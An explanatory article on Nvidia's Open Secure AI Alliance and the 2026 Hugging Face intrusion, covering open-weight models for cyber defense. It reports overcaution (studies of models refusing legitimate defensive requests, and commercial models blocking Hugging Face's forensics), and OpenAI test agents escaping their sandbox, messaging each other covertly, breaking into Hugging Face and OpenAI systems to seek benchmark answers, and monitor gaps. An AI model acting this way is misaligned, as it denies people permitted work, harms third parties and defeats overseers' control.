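# The Open Secure AI Alliance: Nvidia's coalition for open AI in cyber defense

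## What are open models and AI agents, and why do cyber defenders use them?

The Open Secure AI Alliance is a coalition of technology companies and foundations that the chip maker Nvidia launched on 27 July 2026. Its members build and share open tools for protecting software and AI agents from attack. Nvidia argued in the founding announcement, *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, that people who defend computer networks need AI models they can inspect, adapt and run on their own machines. Defenders who already use such models do so because running them on their own machines keeps the data from an attack in-house and means no outside provider can refuse the work.

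### Open-source, open-weight and closed models

A language model is a very large set of numbers and the code that uses them to turn input text into output text. Training sets the numbers, which engineers call parameters or weights. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, and everyone else has to send requests to someone who has them.

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and users access the model through an app or an API (a connection that lets one program call another). Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5 work this way. Some developers let customers fine-tune a closed model (train it further on their own examples), but customers don't receive the resulting weights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sets out seven levels of access, from models that no outsider can use to models with everything published. People usually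 call a model "closed" if its weights can't be downloaded.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) uses a stricter definition, which requires the complete weights, the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into the units the model works on), a full description of the architecture, and enough code to run the model on any input and see the probabilities it calculates. Open-weight models include Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1, and GLM-5.2 from the Chinese developer Z.AI. Users can fine-tune these models and run them on a machine with no internet connection.

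Users of open-weight models usually do not get the training data or the training code, so they can examine the finished model but cannot check what went into it. Open-source models differ on this point. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition of open source software, has a separate definition for AI. It requires that anyone be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose without asking permission. The developer must also publish the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The definition does not require developers to release the data itself, and *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) notes that people still dispute this. Its table reserves the label "fully open source" for systems that also release the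 data.

Apertus 1.5, from the Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the supercomputing centre CSCS, meets the stricter standard. Its developers released the weights, the training datasets, the code, the recipes and the intermediate versions of the model. They are also frank about the price. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus 1.5*, write that fully open models are increasingly rare and still trail open-weight models in capability. A defender who wants the strongest model that will run in-house will therefore usually end up with an open-weight one, whatever people call it. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that most of the leading models that go by the name "open source" are really open-weight. (Z.AI co-wrote that framework with Concordia AI, a safety organisation, so one of its two authors sells what it describes.)

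| What a user can do | Closed model | Open-weight model | Open-source model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Outputs, and whatever the developer chooses to publish | Weights and architecture, but not the training data | Weights, training code, and the data or a detailed account of it |
| Change | Instructions; sometimes fine-tuning through the developer's service | The weights themselves, within the licence | The weights, and the training process behind them |
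| Run offline | No | Yes, with enough hardware | Yes, with enough hardware |
| Keep private | No: inputs go to the provider | Yes, if the user runs it locally | Yes, if the user runs it locally |

A company that rents an open-weight model from a hosting firm still sends its data outside the company, just as it would with a closed model. The largest open-weight models also take substantial computing power and expertise to run, as Tse and colleagues note. Licences vary too. Most people don't count Meta's Llama models as open source because of the restrictions in their licences.

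A developer can also release a closed model's weights at any time, but cannot recall the copies that defenders and attackers have downloaded. If someone finds a flaw, the provider of a closed model can fix it for every user at once, while the developer of an open-weight model can only publish an update and hope that people install it. Bengio and colleagues add that users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards far more easily than a closed model's.

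### The model, the harness and the agent

A model on its own produces text, so it can write a database query but cannot run it. An agent is an AI system that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a command line, a browser or a database, with little or no human oversight.

The harness is the software around the model that turns its text into actions. According to Modular's *Agent harnesses*, the harness keeps track of the conversation, offers the model a set of tools, approves actions before executing them, returns the results, and decides whether to prompt the model again or stop. A good harness also records every step. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains that when the company tests "an agent", it tests the harness and the model together.

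A small system from Norway makes the division of labour easy to see. Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026), in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, start from an alert on a web server that reads "Suspicious behaviour" and nothing more. The researchers pull the logs for the 25 minutes before the alert and the five minutes after it. The harness runs one overview query, which counts the events and ranks the most frequent warnings and network addresses, and passes the result to the model with the alert. Then the loop begins:

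1. The model plans. It picks up to four ready-made queries from a menu, may write one database query of its own, and must choose keywords for a text search of the remaining logs.
2. The harness checks the plan and carries it out. It accepts a home-made query only if the query reads data without altering any, holds it to the time window, and caps the number of rows that come back.
3. The model, with a fresh prompt, summarises the evidence. In the published example it found 286 failed logins, all on one user's account and all from one address.
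4. The model, prompted again, gives a verdict: malicious, benign, uncertain, or in need of more evidence. The last of these sends the case back to the first step, once at most. Here the verdict was malicious, and the model proposed resetting the user's password and turning on multi-factor authentication, which demands a second proof of identity at login.

The system only makes a proposal, and a person has to reset the password. This limit comes from the harness. If the researchers had added a tool that resets passwords, the same model could have called it.

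Eilertsen and his co-authors do not consider their system a proper agent, because its steps always run in the same order. A fuller agent chooses each step based on the result of the last one. *ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025) provides a test environment for such agents, built from a fictional company's logs in 57 database tables. The agent writes a query, gets rows back, and writes another query until it submits an answer or runs out of steps.

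The Norwegian results show how much the harness contributes. The researchers first gave four fairly small models only the alert and the overview. In 100 runs each on logs of a real attack sequence, none of the four returned the verdict "malicious". With the harness fetching evidence, the same models got it right in 81 to 100 per cent of runs. On harmless logs, they wrongly returned "malicious" in only 2 of 400 runs, although one of them, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, answered "uncertain" every time, which leaves all the work to the analyst. This was one attack and one invented alert, so the percentages would not carry over to a working security team, but the jump from zero is harder to dismiss. Two of the four were open-weight models, which the researchers ran on a single Nvidia 4090 graphics card, completing 100 investigations in under an hour.

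Security engineers therefore consider the whole agent stack, meaning all the layers that determine what an agent can do. These are the model, the harness, the identity the agent uses to log in, its permissions, its isolation from other systems, its guardrails, its logs and the means of recovering when it goes wrong.

### Guardrails, and why they stop defenders

A guardrail is a check that blocks or changes what goes into a model, what comes out of it, or what an agent does. The rule that the Norwegian system may only read the database is a guardrail on actions. Providers of closed models use other guardrails, such as filters that screen requests and answers. Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, which has a similar effect but is built into the model. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the provider's filters and retrain it to stop refusing.

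Guardrails on commercial AI models can block defenders because studying an attack involves the same words as carrying one out. Suppose an analyst finds a strange program on a server and asks how its persistence mechanism works, meaning how it survives a restart. An attacker looking for techniques might type the same question. Reading the logs of an attack can be worse, because the analyst has to paste in the attacker's own commands and code. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, had this problem in July 2026, when commercial providers' guardrails blocked its investigation of an intrusion.

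*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how often AI models refuse defenders' requests, using 2,390 requests from a student competition in which teams defend live systems against professional attackers. All the requests were legitimate, but the models refused 12.2 per cent of them. They refused 30.5 per cent of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2 per cent of the rest. Refusals reached 43.8 per cent for system hardening (closing off ways into a machine) and 34.3 per cent for malware analysis, while the models refused no requests for log analysis.

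Models refused more often when users claimed to have permission. They refused 21.8 per cent of requests containing a phrase like "I'm on the blue team" (security jargon for the defending side), but 13.7 per cent of the same requests when the researchers removed the phrase. The researchers suspect that the models had learned to treat such claims as a trick, since attackers use them too. A classifier given only the overall meaning of a request predicted refusals well, while one given only the presence of attack vocabulary and claims of permission did little better than chance, so the models weren't simply applying a list of banned words.

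These rates are out of date. The models tested were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, all from 2024, and refusals included vague, generic advice as well as outright denials. Providers still face the same problem, because a typed request doesn't prove who sent it. They have to let more attackers through, turn more defenders away, or find another way to establish who the customer is. Defenders who run an open-weight model themselves don't need a provider's approval, but the model may still refuse. Llama 3.3 refused 6.6 per cent of the requests, compared with 19.5 per cent for Claude.

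### Before, during and after an intrusion

Security teams plan their work around a cycle. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) long described it in four phases, which Saylor Academy's *NIST SP 800-61* reproduces: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. NIST (2025) finalised a revision that treats preparation as part of everyday risk management, and detection, response and recovery as the handling of each incident. Lessons from all these activities go back into preparation.

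Before an intrusion, defenders spend most of their effort finding and fixing software flaws. The worst kind is a zero-day, which attackers can exploit before the software's maker has a fix, leaving defenders zero days to patch. AI now does some of the searching. Microsoft's MDASH is a harness that directs several specialised agents to look for bugs, debate whether each one is real, and prove that an attacker could exploit it. The proof helps maintainers, who would otherwise have to check every speculative bug report themselves. Attackers could use a similar tool to find flaws to exploit.

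Monitoring software raises more alerts than analysts can read, most of them false, and tired analysts miss the real ones. Models can do the first sorting, known as triage, which the Norwegian system attempts on a small scale. Hugging Face was using a language model to triage its security data in July 2026, which is how it first noticed its intruder.

Containment means cutting the attacker off by isolating machines, cancelling stolen passwords and keys, and closing the hole that let the attacker in. Teams then remove whatever the attacker left behind and rebuild the damaged systems. They often have to go back to detection halfway through, because cleaning one machine turns up signs of trouble on another. The evidence that AI helps is weakest for this stage of the work. An agent can propose steps, as in the password example, but a wrong step can take down a working service. Hugging Face's *Security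 incident disclosure* (2026) describes AI doing the detection and the later analysis but doesn't credit it with any of the containment.

Forensics means reconstructing what the attacker did. According to Wu and colleagues, analysts start from one alert, or from a suspicious account or address, pull every event connected with it, look for new leads in those events, and repeat. Along the way they collect indicators of compromise, which are traces such as addresses or file names that others can use to recognise the same intruder. The work is slow and involves a lot of reading, which suits agents well. Hugging Face had agents go through more than 17,000 recorded events and said this took hours instead of the usual days. A model on the defender's own machines is also most useful in forensics, because the logs contain the attacker's commands, which set off guardrails. The logs can also refer to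 live passwords and keys, which no company wants to send to an outside service during a break-in.

Afterwards the team restores normal service and works out what to change. A careful team gives the same attention to a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. For example, a stolen password might fail only because the login also requires a code from the owner's phone. The thief could still use that password on another system that doesn't require a code.

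## What happened at Hugging Face in July 2026?

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems, the live machines that run its service. The agents were looking for the answers to their test, and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face.

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures how well a model can find and exploit flaws in software. To see the most its models could do, OpenAI ran them without the filters that screen customers' requests. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the incident. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI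 sells to the public, played a smaller part.

OpenAI had given the agents no direct internet access during the test, but on 8 July the agents got past the controls around the test environment. They inferred that Hugging Face might store solutions to their tasks and found access keys that some of its users had left exposed online. On 11 July they uploaded datasets that made Hugging Face's servers reveal internal secrets and then run the agents' commands.

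The break-in did not improve the agents' results on the test. Most of them already had the expected answer to their task, but some had read that ExploitGym's published grader also checks how a model reached its answer, and had told the others. Many therefore kept attacking Hugging Face for days after they had the answer. OpenAI's own version of the grader did not check how they had reached it.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. It could tell that an autonomous agent had carried out the attack, and it suggested that the agent ran on either a jailbroken commercial model or an unrestricted open-weight one. Both guesses proved wrong on 21 July, when OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible.

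Hugging Face published a technical timeline on 27 July, the day Nvidia launched the alliance. On 28 July OpenAI added that the research model was a prototype it had never meant to release and had now deactivated. It also said that the agents had used four accounts on four other services. By then it had admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme, which gives vetted security workers fewer refusals or stronger models. On 29 July it said that the security company CrowdStrike and the research groups METR and Redwood Research were checking its findings. OpenAI's full technical report followed on 26 August.

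### What the agents reached

Hugging Face's interactive replay, *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, shows 17,613 recorded actions between 9 and 13 July. The count includes the agents' preparations on another company's servers before the break-in. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the technology firm noze, gives daily totals, including 7,677 actions (44 per cent) on Saturday 11 July. Most of the 17,613 actions failed, but the agents could follow each failure with another attempt almost at once.

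OpenAI reported in August that the agents had run their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and taken full control of at least one machine. They obtained passwords and keys for the production systems, read a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a foothold on one server to administrator-level access across several clusters (groups of machines managed together) in less than 13 hours. Someone at Hugging Face had made the ordinary mistake of giving a shared account far more permissions than it needed, so a single stolen credential gave access to several clusters.

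Hugging Face confirmed that the agents had opened five datasets containing solutions to ExploitGym and a related benchmark, CyberGym. They also read an internal database but didn't alter it, and network records ruled out bulk copying. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models, datasets and apps on its site, and its published software packages matched the expected versions.

On 16 July Hugging Face was still checking whether the agents had reached customers' or partners' data. By 27 July it had concluded that they had reached none except logs of search queries. That conclusion does not quite fit OpenAI's later report that agents downloaded a 731-megabyte private CyberGym file from a user's account and copied a few rows of a private dataset into a public one. The companies' accounts of Hugging Face's source code also differ slightly. Hugging Face found no unauthorised changes,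 while OpenAI wrote that agents had modified a private repository on 13 July and opened a draft proposal to change the code. The proposal never became part of any release, so both companies agree that the software Hugging Face's users download was safe.

### How Hugging Face noticed

Hugging Face wrote in its disclosure that the language model it uses to triage security data raised the first alarm, and that correlating several signals exposed the intrusion.

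According to noze's summary of the later timeline, several monitoring systems picked up signs of the attack while it was under way, but the team did not connect them or raise their priority in time. Rob T. Lee, writing for the security training institute SANS, also says that the agents' early probing produced faint signals, each too minor to trigger an escalation. Lee co-wrote a post-mortem of the incident that Hugging Face's team reviewed.

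The two versions are consistent if the correlation came late. On Thursday 16 July, Hugging Face wrote that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", which suggests Monday 13 July, the day the agents' activity stopped. If so, the agents were inside for most of a weekend before anyone acted. Hugging Face has since made sure that a serious alert reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week, which is consistent with a weekend delay.

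### The models that refused and the model that didn't

The security team then had to go through the log of the agents' commands to work out what they had done. It first tried using leading commercial models, but the providers' guardrails blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack code.

Hugging Face didn't name the models at first. *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* (James, 2026) identified them on 24 July as Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus, and Hugging Face confirmed this in its timeline three days later. Hugging Face had said in its July disclosure that using commercial models "did not work", but in the timeline it said only that they refused "a large part of that work" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). The guardrails had treated analysing an exploit as if it were launching one. Campbell and colleagues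 had measured the same confusion in requests from a student competition, but here it delayed a company's response to a real break-in.

Anthropic was under pressure to keep those guardrails strict. In June, the Trump administration had used export controls to block distribution of Fable 5 after reports that people could bypass its limits on cyber tasks, according to Forlini (2026) in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*. After Hugging Face's disclosure, David Sacks, the administration's former AI adviser, complained that guardrails had "actually impaired defensive security".

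The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, and ran it on Hugging Face's own machines. Z.AI had released the model only on 16 June, under a licence that lets anyone use and modify it (NVIDIA, 2026). Hugging Face used a version that Nvidia had compressed to reduce its memory use, so Nvidia had a small part in the episode it later cited.

GLM-5.2 helped the team decode the commands and stolen data that the agents had scrambled. This mattered for the clean-up, because the team then found four times as many stolen secrets as a simple search of the logs had turned up. GLM-5.2 also built the interface the investigators used to browse the record. With its help they reconstructed the order of events, listed the credentials the agents had touched, and separated real damage from decoys. None of the attack data, including the live credentials in it, left the company.

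That the analysis took hours instead of days is Hugging Face's own estimate, since nobody repeated the work by hand. The estimate is easy to believe, because an analyst who spent one minute on each of the 17,613 actions would need almost 300 hours. But the hours cover only the first analysis, and the full timeline appeared two weeks after the attack ended.

The agents had filled the record with running commentary and scraps of benchmark code, and Lee writes that investigators could not tell some of this code from real rootkits (programs that hide an attacker's presence on a machine). The team chose not to resolve these doubts, and Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies.

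### Did GLM-5.2 contain the intrusion?

When Nvidia launched the alliance, it wrote that closed tools had blocked the forensic work and that Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2 on its own machines to study the agents' actions "and contain the intrusion".

The first half of that claim is right, but the second half goes further than Hugging Face's disclosure, in which the company described using GLM-5.2 for forensic analysis. The company listed its containment measures separately and didn't mention the model in connection with any of them. It closed the flaws that had let the agents in, removed their foothold, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. The recorded activity ended on 13 July after the security team cut network access, and the investigators ran their analysis over the full log of the attack.

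Five days before the launch, the headline of Shen (2026), *China's Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue*, credited the model with containment, as Nvidia later did (Zhipu is another name for Z.AI). OpenAI may have added to the confusion on 21 July, when it wrote that Hugging Face "had already begun containment and forensic reconstruction with their own open-source models". The phrase "with their own open-source models" could apply to the forensics alone or to the containment as well. Quartz (2026) then repeated Nvidia's version. By October, EconoTimes' *Chinese Reports Link Hugging Face Breach to AI-Agent Security Risks* (2026) gave a clearer order of events, placing GLM-5.2 in the forensic review, after the security team had contained the intrusion.

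Nvidia's sentence can be read generously. Containment includes replacing stolen credentials, and a team can only replace the ones it knows about. If the list of stolen credentials came from GLM-5.2's analysis, the model helped to lock the agents out for good. Hugging Face may well have used the analysis that way, but it didn't say so in its disclosure, and people still had to lock the agents out.

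Forlini's first article credits the Chinese model with detecting the attack, but Hugging Face said only that a language model had done the sorting, without naming the model.

Nvidia also left out Hugging Face's caveat that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Hugging Face said it was passing its feedback to the providers, and it advised other defenders to choose and test a capable model that they can run on their own machines before an incident, so that it is ready when a provider's model refuses. That is a more modest conclusion than the alliance's general case for open models. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, whose business is built on open models, was less restrained. He told Forlini that they "let us do that work without asking anyone's permission".

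### What OpenAI noticed, and when

OpenAI had several chances to catch its agents before they reached Hugging Face. The dates below come mostly from its August report.

| Date in 2026 | At OpenAI | At Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | |
| 27 June | Monitoring software raises an alert. Staff trace it to an ExploitGym run and let the run continue | |
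| 5 July | Responders find that agents have taken administrator control of an internal service, and shut the service down | |
| 7 July | Cyber tests resume after repairs | |
| 11–13 July | | Agents break in, and the security team cuts them off |
| 16 July | | The company discloses the intrusion |
| 17 July | Staff ask Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion has affected OpenAI's data | |
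| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems starts an investigation | |
| 20 July | Staff find Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and get in touch | Staff reply that they have already replaced two of them because of the intrusion |
| 21 July | The company announces that its models were responsible | |

OpenAI learned from the exchange on 20 July what its agents had done. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) reconstructs the same sequence of events from a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference in early August.

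People missed the early warnings because each knew only part of what was happening. The leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not realize that agents were messaging one another, although another team had seen them do it in May. The leaders repaired the service and allowed the tests to restart, and a day later the agents were back on the internet.

OpenAI also had software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it wasn't running it on these tests. The company now says its current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This may be true, but during its retrospective review OpenAI tuned the monitor to catch the kinds of behaviour it already knew had occurred, so the result looks better than it would in a fresh test.

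The alert of 19 July concerned a separate attack, on OpenAI itself. The agents were still moving through OpenAI's research systems six days after Hugging Face had shut them out, and they gained administrator access to a cluster there. They could read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

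Given these dates, some of the July accounts need correcting. In its first statement, OpenAI claimed that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". The team did discover the agents' activity on OpenAI's own systems, but connected it with Hugging Face only after Hugging Face had ended the intrusion and disclosed it publicly. Reuters, which Quartz cites, had the order right when it reported that OpenAI detected the hacking only after the threat was over and the FBI had been told. James's headline, that OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face, is fair as a count but suggests that OpenAI knew and kept quiet. On OpenAI's account, it was unaware for nearly all of those days and told Hugging Face the day it found out.

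Most of this account relies on OpenAI's own statements. CrowdStrike checked key findings, but OpenAI was paying it. METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis on 26 August, but OpenAI had asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports. That period excludes all the early warnings and the days in which OpenAI worked out what had happened. OpenAI's admissions, including that some early signals should have led to an earlier response, are unflattering enough to be credible. Other investigators may test them, since the Alabama attorney general's office subpoenaed the company in the week OpenAI's report came out.

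### The cases at Anthropic and Meta

On 31 July, ten days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had attacked outside targets during tests. A configuration error had left the tests connected to the internet, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026), and one attack spread to the infrastructure of a real cybersecurity company. Unlike OpenAI's agents, which had broken through controls to get online, Anthropic's models had a connection from the start. Axios reported in late August that Meta had since said its models also hacked real systems during testing before release.

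## Who belongs to the alliance, who stayed out, and who runs it?

Nvidia announced the alliance on 27 July 2026, six days after OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Hugging Face joined on the first day, along with Microsoft, IBM, Cisco and about thirty others. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the laboratories best known for closed models, did not join. Membership passed 120 within eight days. On 2 September, Nvidia handed the alliance to the Linux Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Linux and many other open source projects.

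### Counting the members

Press reports of the launch put the number of founding members at from about 24 to more than 40. The most reliable figure is 37, because it comes from a list of names in the Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026), published on launch day. The list includes Nvidia and the foundation itself.

Most of the other figures look like cautious roundings of the same list. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) names two founders and "more than 25 other companies", which makes at least 28. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic absent from Nvidia-led Open Secure AI Alliance* gives "over 30", and StorageReview's *NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance Launches With 35+ Members* gives more than 35. Muncaster (2026) wrote "nearly 40" in *NVIDIA's Open Security AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names*. All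 of these are consistent with 37 members. A week later, SiliconANGLE gave "roughly two dozen" founders, which is too low.

The Linux Foundation's list of participants has 37 names. StorageReview's list has nine others, including GitHub, Mistral, Uber and Zscaler, which brings the total to 46. Companies were evidently still joining while reporters were writing, so the count of "more than 40" in Linuxiac's *NVIDIA and Linux Foundation Form Open Secure AI Alliance* is probably right for slightly after the Linux Foundation made its list.

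The figure of more than 50 seems to refer to the companies that signed an open letter, not to the alliance's members. The letter, signed in the days before the launch, asked the US government not to restrict open-weight models. eWeek's *Anthropic Denies Supporting Open-Weight AI Ban, Urges Safety Tests* (2026) gives "more than 50" as the number of companies behind it. Many firms signed the letter and joined the alliance within four days, so the two totals are easy to mix up.

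By 4 August, SiliconANGLE was reporting more than 120 members. NVIDIA has since updated its launch announcement to list 122. All 37 launch-day members are still there, so 85 have joined since. NVIDIA calls every member an "inaugural partner", including Amazon, which was not on the launch-day list but had joined by 4 August, and G42, the Abu Dhabi technology group. The Linux Foundation's list is therefore the better source for who was there at the start.

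The member lists differ slightly. SiliconANGLE named the investment company BlackRock as a member, but BlackRock isn't on Nvidia's updated list. It may have withdrawn, or the report may have been wrong. Canonical, which makes the Ubuntu version of Linux, is on the list, and Goodtech's *NVIDIA confie son alliance de sécurité IA à la Linux Foundation* (2026) presented its arrival as news on 7 September. That article still gave the total as "more than 120", so growth had nearly stopped after the first week.

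The 122 names are also fewer than 122 independent companies. GitHub appears beside its owner, Microsoft, and Red Hat beside its owner, IBM.

### What kinds of organisation joined

Nvidia lists the members alphabetically. The grouping below is approximate because several companies fit in more than one row. Nvidia, for example, makes chips and releases open models.

| Kind of member | Examples from Nvidia's updated list |
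|---|---|
| Chips, chip design and hardware | Nvidia, Intel, Samsung Electronics, Cadence, Synopsys, Dell Technologies, HPE, Lenovo |
| Cloud and network services | Amazon, Microsoft, Akamai, Cloudflare, Crusoe |
| Security vendors | CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, SentinelOne, Fortinet, Check Point, Okta, Wiz, Zscaler |
| Model developers | Mistral, Cohere, SpaceXAI, Thinking Machines Lab, Reflection AI, Nous Research, NAVER |
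| Business software and developer tools | Salesforce, SAP, ServiceNow, Databricks, GitHub, Hugging Face, LangChain |
| Foundations and open source projects | Linux Foundation, Mozilla, EleutherAI, vLLM, OpenClaw |
| Telecoms operators | SK Telecom, NTT |
| Companies that mainly use such tools | Capital One, Visa, DoorDash, Uber, Pinterest |

About two dozen of the 122 members are security vendors. The last row is much shorter, although the alliance exists to help defenders, and banks, shops and hospitals all have networks to defend. Capital One and DoorDash joined at launch, and Visa joined later. The list includes no hospital, power company, university or government body, so the people who would have to rely on the alliance's tools in an emergency have few representatives in it.

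No Chinese model developer belongs either. Z.AI, whose GLM-5.2 Nvidia cited in its case for the alliance, isn't a member, and neither are DeepSeek or Moonshot AI. American officials were considering restrictions on Chinese models at the time, which may explain their absence.

Meta and AMD are on neither the launch-day list nor the longer one. Meta releases the Llama models and had signed the July letter, and AMD is Nvidia's main competitor in graphics chips for AI. Headlines about the launch mostly overlooked their absence and focused on that of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

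### What members have to do

Joining appears to commit a company to very little. The alliance's home page, *AI security has to be built in the open*, invites members to contribute tools, models or research, work with existing foundations on shared standards, and help shape guidance for policymakers. It lists no minimum contribution, fee or deadline.

Individual companies have made their own promises, usually in general terms. Elastic, which sells search and security software, said it would contribute research, tools and "architectural knowledge". CrowdStrike (2026) presented its membership as support for open models and shared tools, which it wants defenders to use alongside closed frontier models.

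At least eleven of the more than 120 member companies have been publicly linked to specific contributions. In the launch announcement, Nvidia credited seven companies, including itself, with particular pieces of software or research. A week later, SiliconANGLE's report from the Black Hat security conference named at least four more: Okta, Palo Alto Networks, Amazon and Uber. Others may be working without an announcement, and a list that grew by 85 names, most of them in eight days, was bound to include some companies that had not yet built anything. The membership figure measures public support rather than the number of companies writing code.

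### The earlier work: OpenSSF and Akrites

Nvidia wrote that the alliance builds on two existing Linux Foundation efforts. Both deal with the security of open source software in general, and AI systems, like almost all commercial software, contain a lot of it.

The older of the two is the Open Source Security Foundation, or OpenSSF. It develops security tools, publishes recommended practices and trains programmers. The Linux Foundation's *OpenSSF Notes Quarter of Growth with New Members* (2026) reports five new member organisations, the first full edition of a guide to writing secure code in Python, and a new project on automated systems that look for software flaws.

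The Linux Foundation (2026) announced Akrites, a more recent effort, on 25 June, a month before Nvidia launched the alliance, as a response to AI that can find flaws faster than people can repair them. Many widely used open source programs depend on a few maintainers, who may suddenly receive far more reports than they can handle. Akrites gives them a shared incident response team and a single procedure for coordinated disclosure, in which whoever finds a flaw reports it privately and the maintainers get time to prepare a fix before the flaw becomes public.

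Companies in Akrites take on firmer obligations than those in the alliance. Akrites' founding members committed engineers, expertise and money, and the Linux Foundation invites other organisations to join if they contribute engineering work or funding. The alliance has adopted Akrites' aim of finding and disclosing flaws and extended it to models, harnesses and the rest of the agent stack. The launch announcement doesn't explain how the two efforts divide the work. If an alliance member's scanner finds a flaw in a widely used program, Akrites would be the obvious place to report it, but Nvidia didn't describe such an arrangement.

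Akrites also has members that the alliance lacks. Techzine's *Open Secure AI Alliance moves to the Linux Foundation* lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among Akrites' backers, along with Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud division.

### Why are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google missing?

None of the three appears to have explained its absence. The day after the launch, Muncaster wrote that the reason was "not clear", and Tom's Hardware noted the absences without giving a reason.

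One outlet reported a reason for Anthropic's decision to stay out. The Stack's *Anthropic insists it's not pushing open weight AI ban, but* attributes it to chief executive Dario Amodei's concern that people will abuse open-weight models, and cites a letter he published on launch day. The Stack repeated the explanation in September. But the letter on Anthropic's website never mentions the alliance, and the only later change marked in it concerns the credit for a piece of research. Amodei was replying to the July open letter and denying accusations that Anthropic wanted a ban on open-weight models. Unless he gave the reason somewhere else, The Stack seems to have inferred it.

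The inference is reasonable. Amodei agreed with much of the open letter but disputed its claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. Nvidia built the alliance on similar claims, so Amodei would have had trouble signing the launch announcement without contradicting a letter published the same day.

That explanation doesn't work for the other two, Google and OpenAI. Both signed the open letter over the weekend before the launch, Axios reported, so they were willing to support open-weight models in public. OpenAI had hesitated at first. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed the campaign on social media before the company signed, according to HotHardware. Yet both companies stayed out of the alliance, which makes much the same case as the letter. They may have disliked the wording of the announcement,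 in which Nvidia blamed closed AI tools for blocking Hugging Face's investigation. They may also have been unwilling to join a group led by Nvidia, or had too little time to decide. No public evidence supports any of these explanations. Calling their absence a refusal, as Goodtech does in OpenAI's case, assumes that they were invited and declined.

Google has not joined the alliance, but the members include Wiz, a cloud security company that Google agreed in March 2025 to buy for $32 billion. Wiz was not on the launch-day list. Its membership doesn't make Google a member, since Nvidia lists companies separately from their owners, as it does with GitHub and Microsoft.

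All three laboratories do cooperate with competitors on security elsewhere. The closest comparison is the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), which started on 18 July 2024. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and others launch AI cybersecurity consortium* (2024) describes a group of more than a dozen technology companies, including Anthropic, that set out to make AI applications more secure. Since its launch, CoSAI has worked under OASIS, a nonprofit that oversees several dozen open source projects.

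Nvidia already belonged to two bodies with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, CoSAI and Akrites, when it created the alliance. Either could presumably have taken on some of the alliance's technical work, but neither campaigned for open models. A company that sells closed models can fully support "more secure AI applications", but joining the alliance also means backing its request, made in its founding text, that governments treat open models as defensive assets. A company that wants only the technical work can pursue it in other bodies.

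The Linux Foundation announced $12.5 million in grants for open source security, with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among the donors. The money will go through OpenSSF and a related project called Alpha-Omega. OpenAI has also started its own group. TechRadar's *OpenAI reveals group calling for greater cybersecurity protection against AI*, from 28 August, reports that Microsoft and Google signed up. Microsoft therefore belongs to the alliance, Akrites and OpenAI's group.

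The gap still matters for the alliance because only OpenAI had the full record of how its agents came to attack Hugging Face. Kevin Kirkwood, head of security at the software company Exabeam, told Muncaster that the major developers "need to be at the table". Kirkwood also wanted agreed rules on who is liable when an agent goes beyond what its operator authorised, which the alliance has not proposed.

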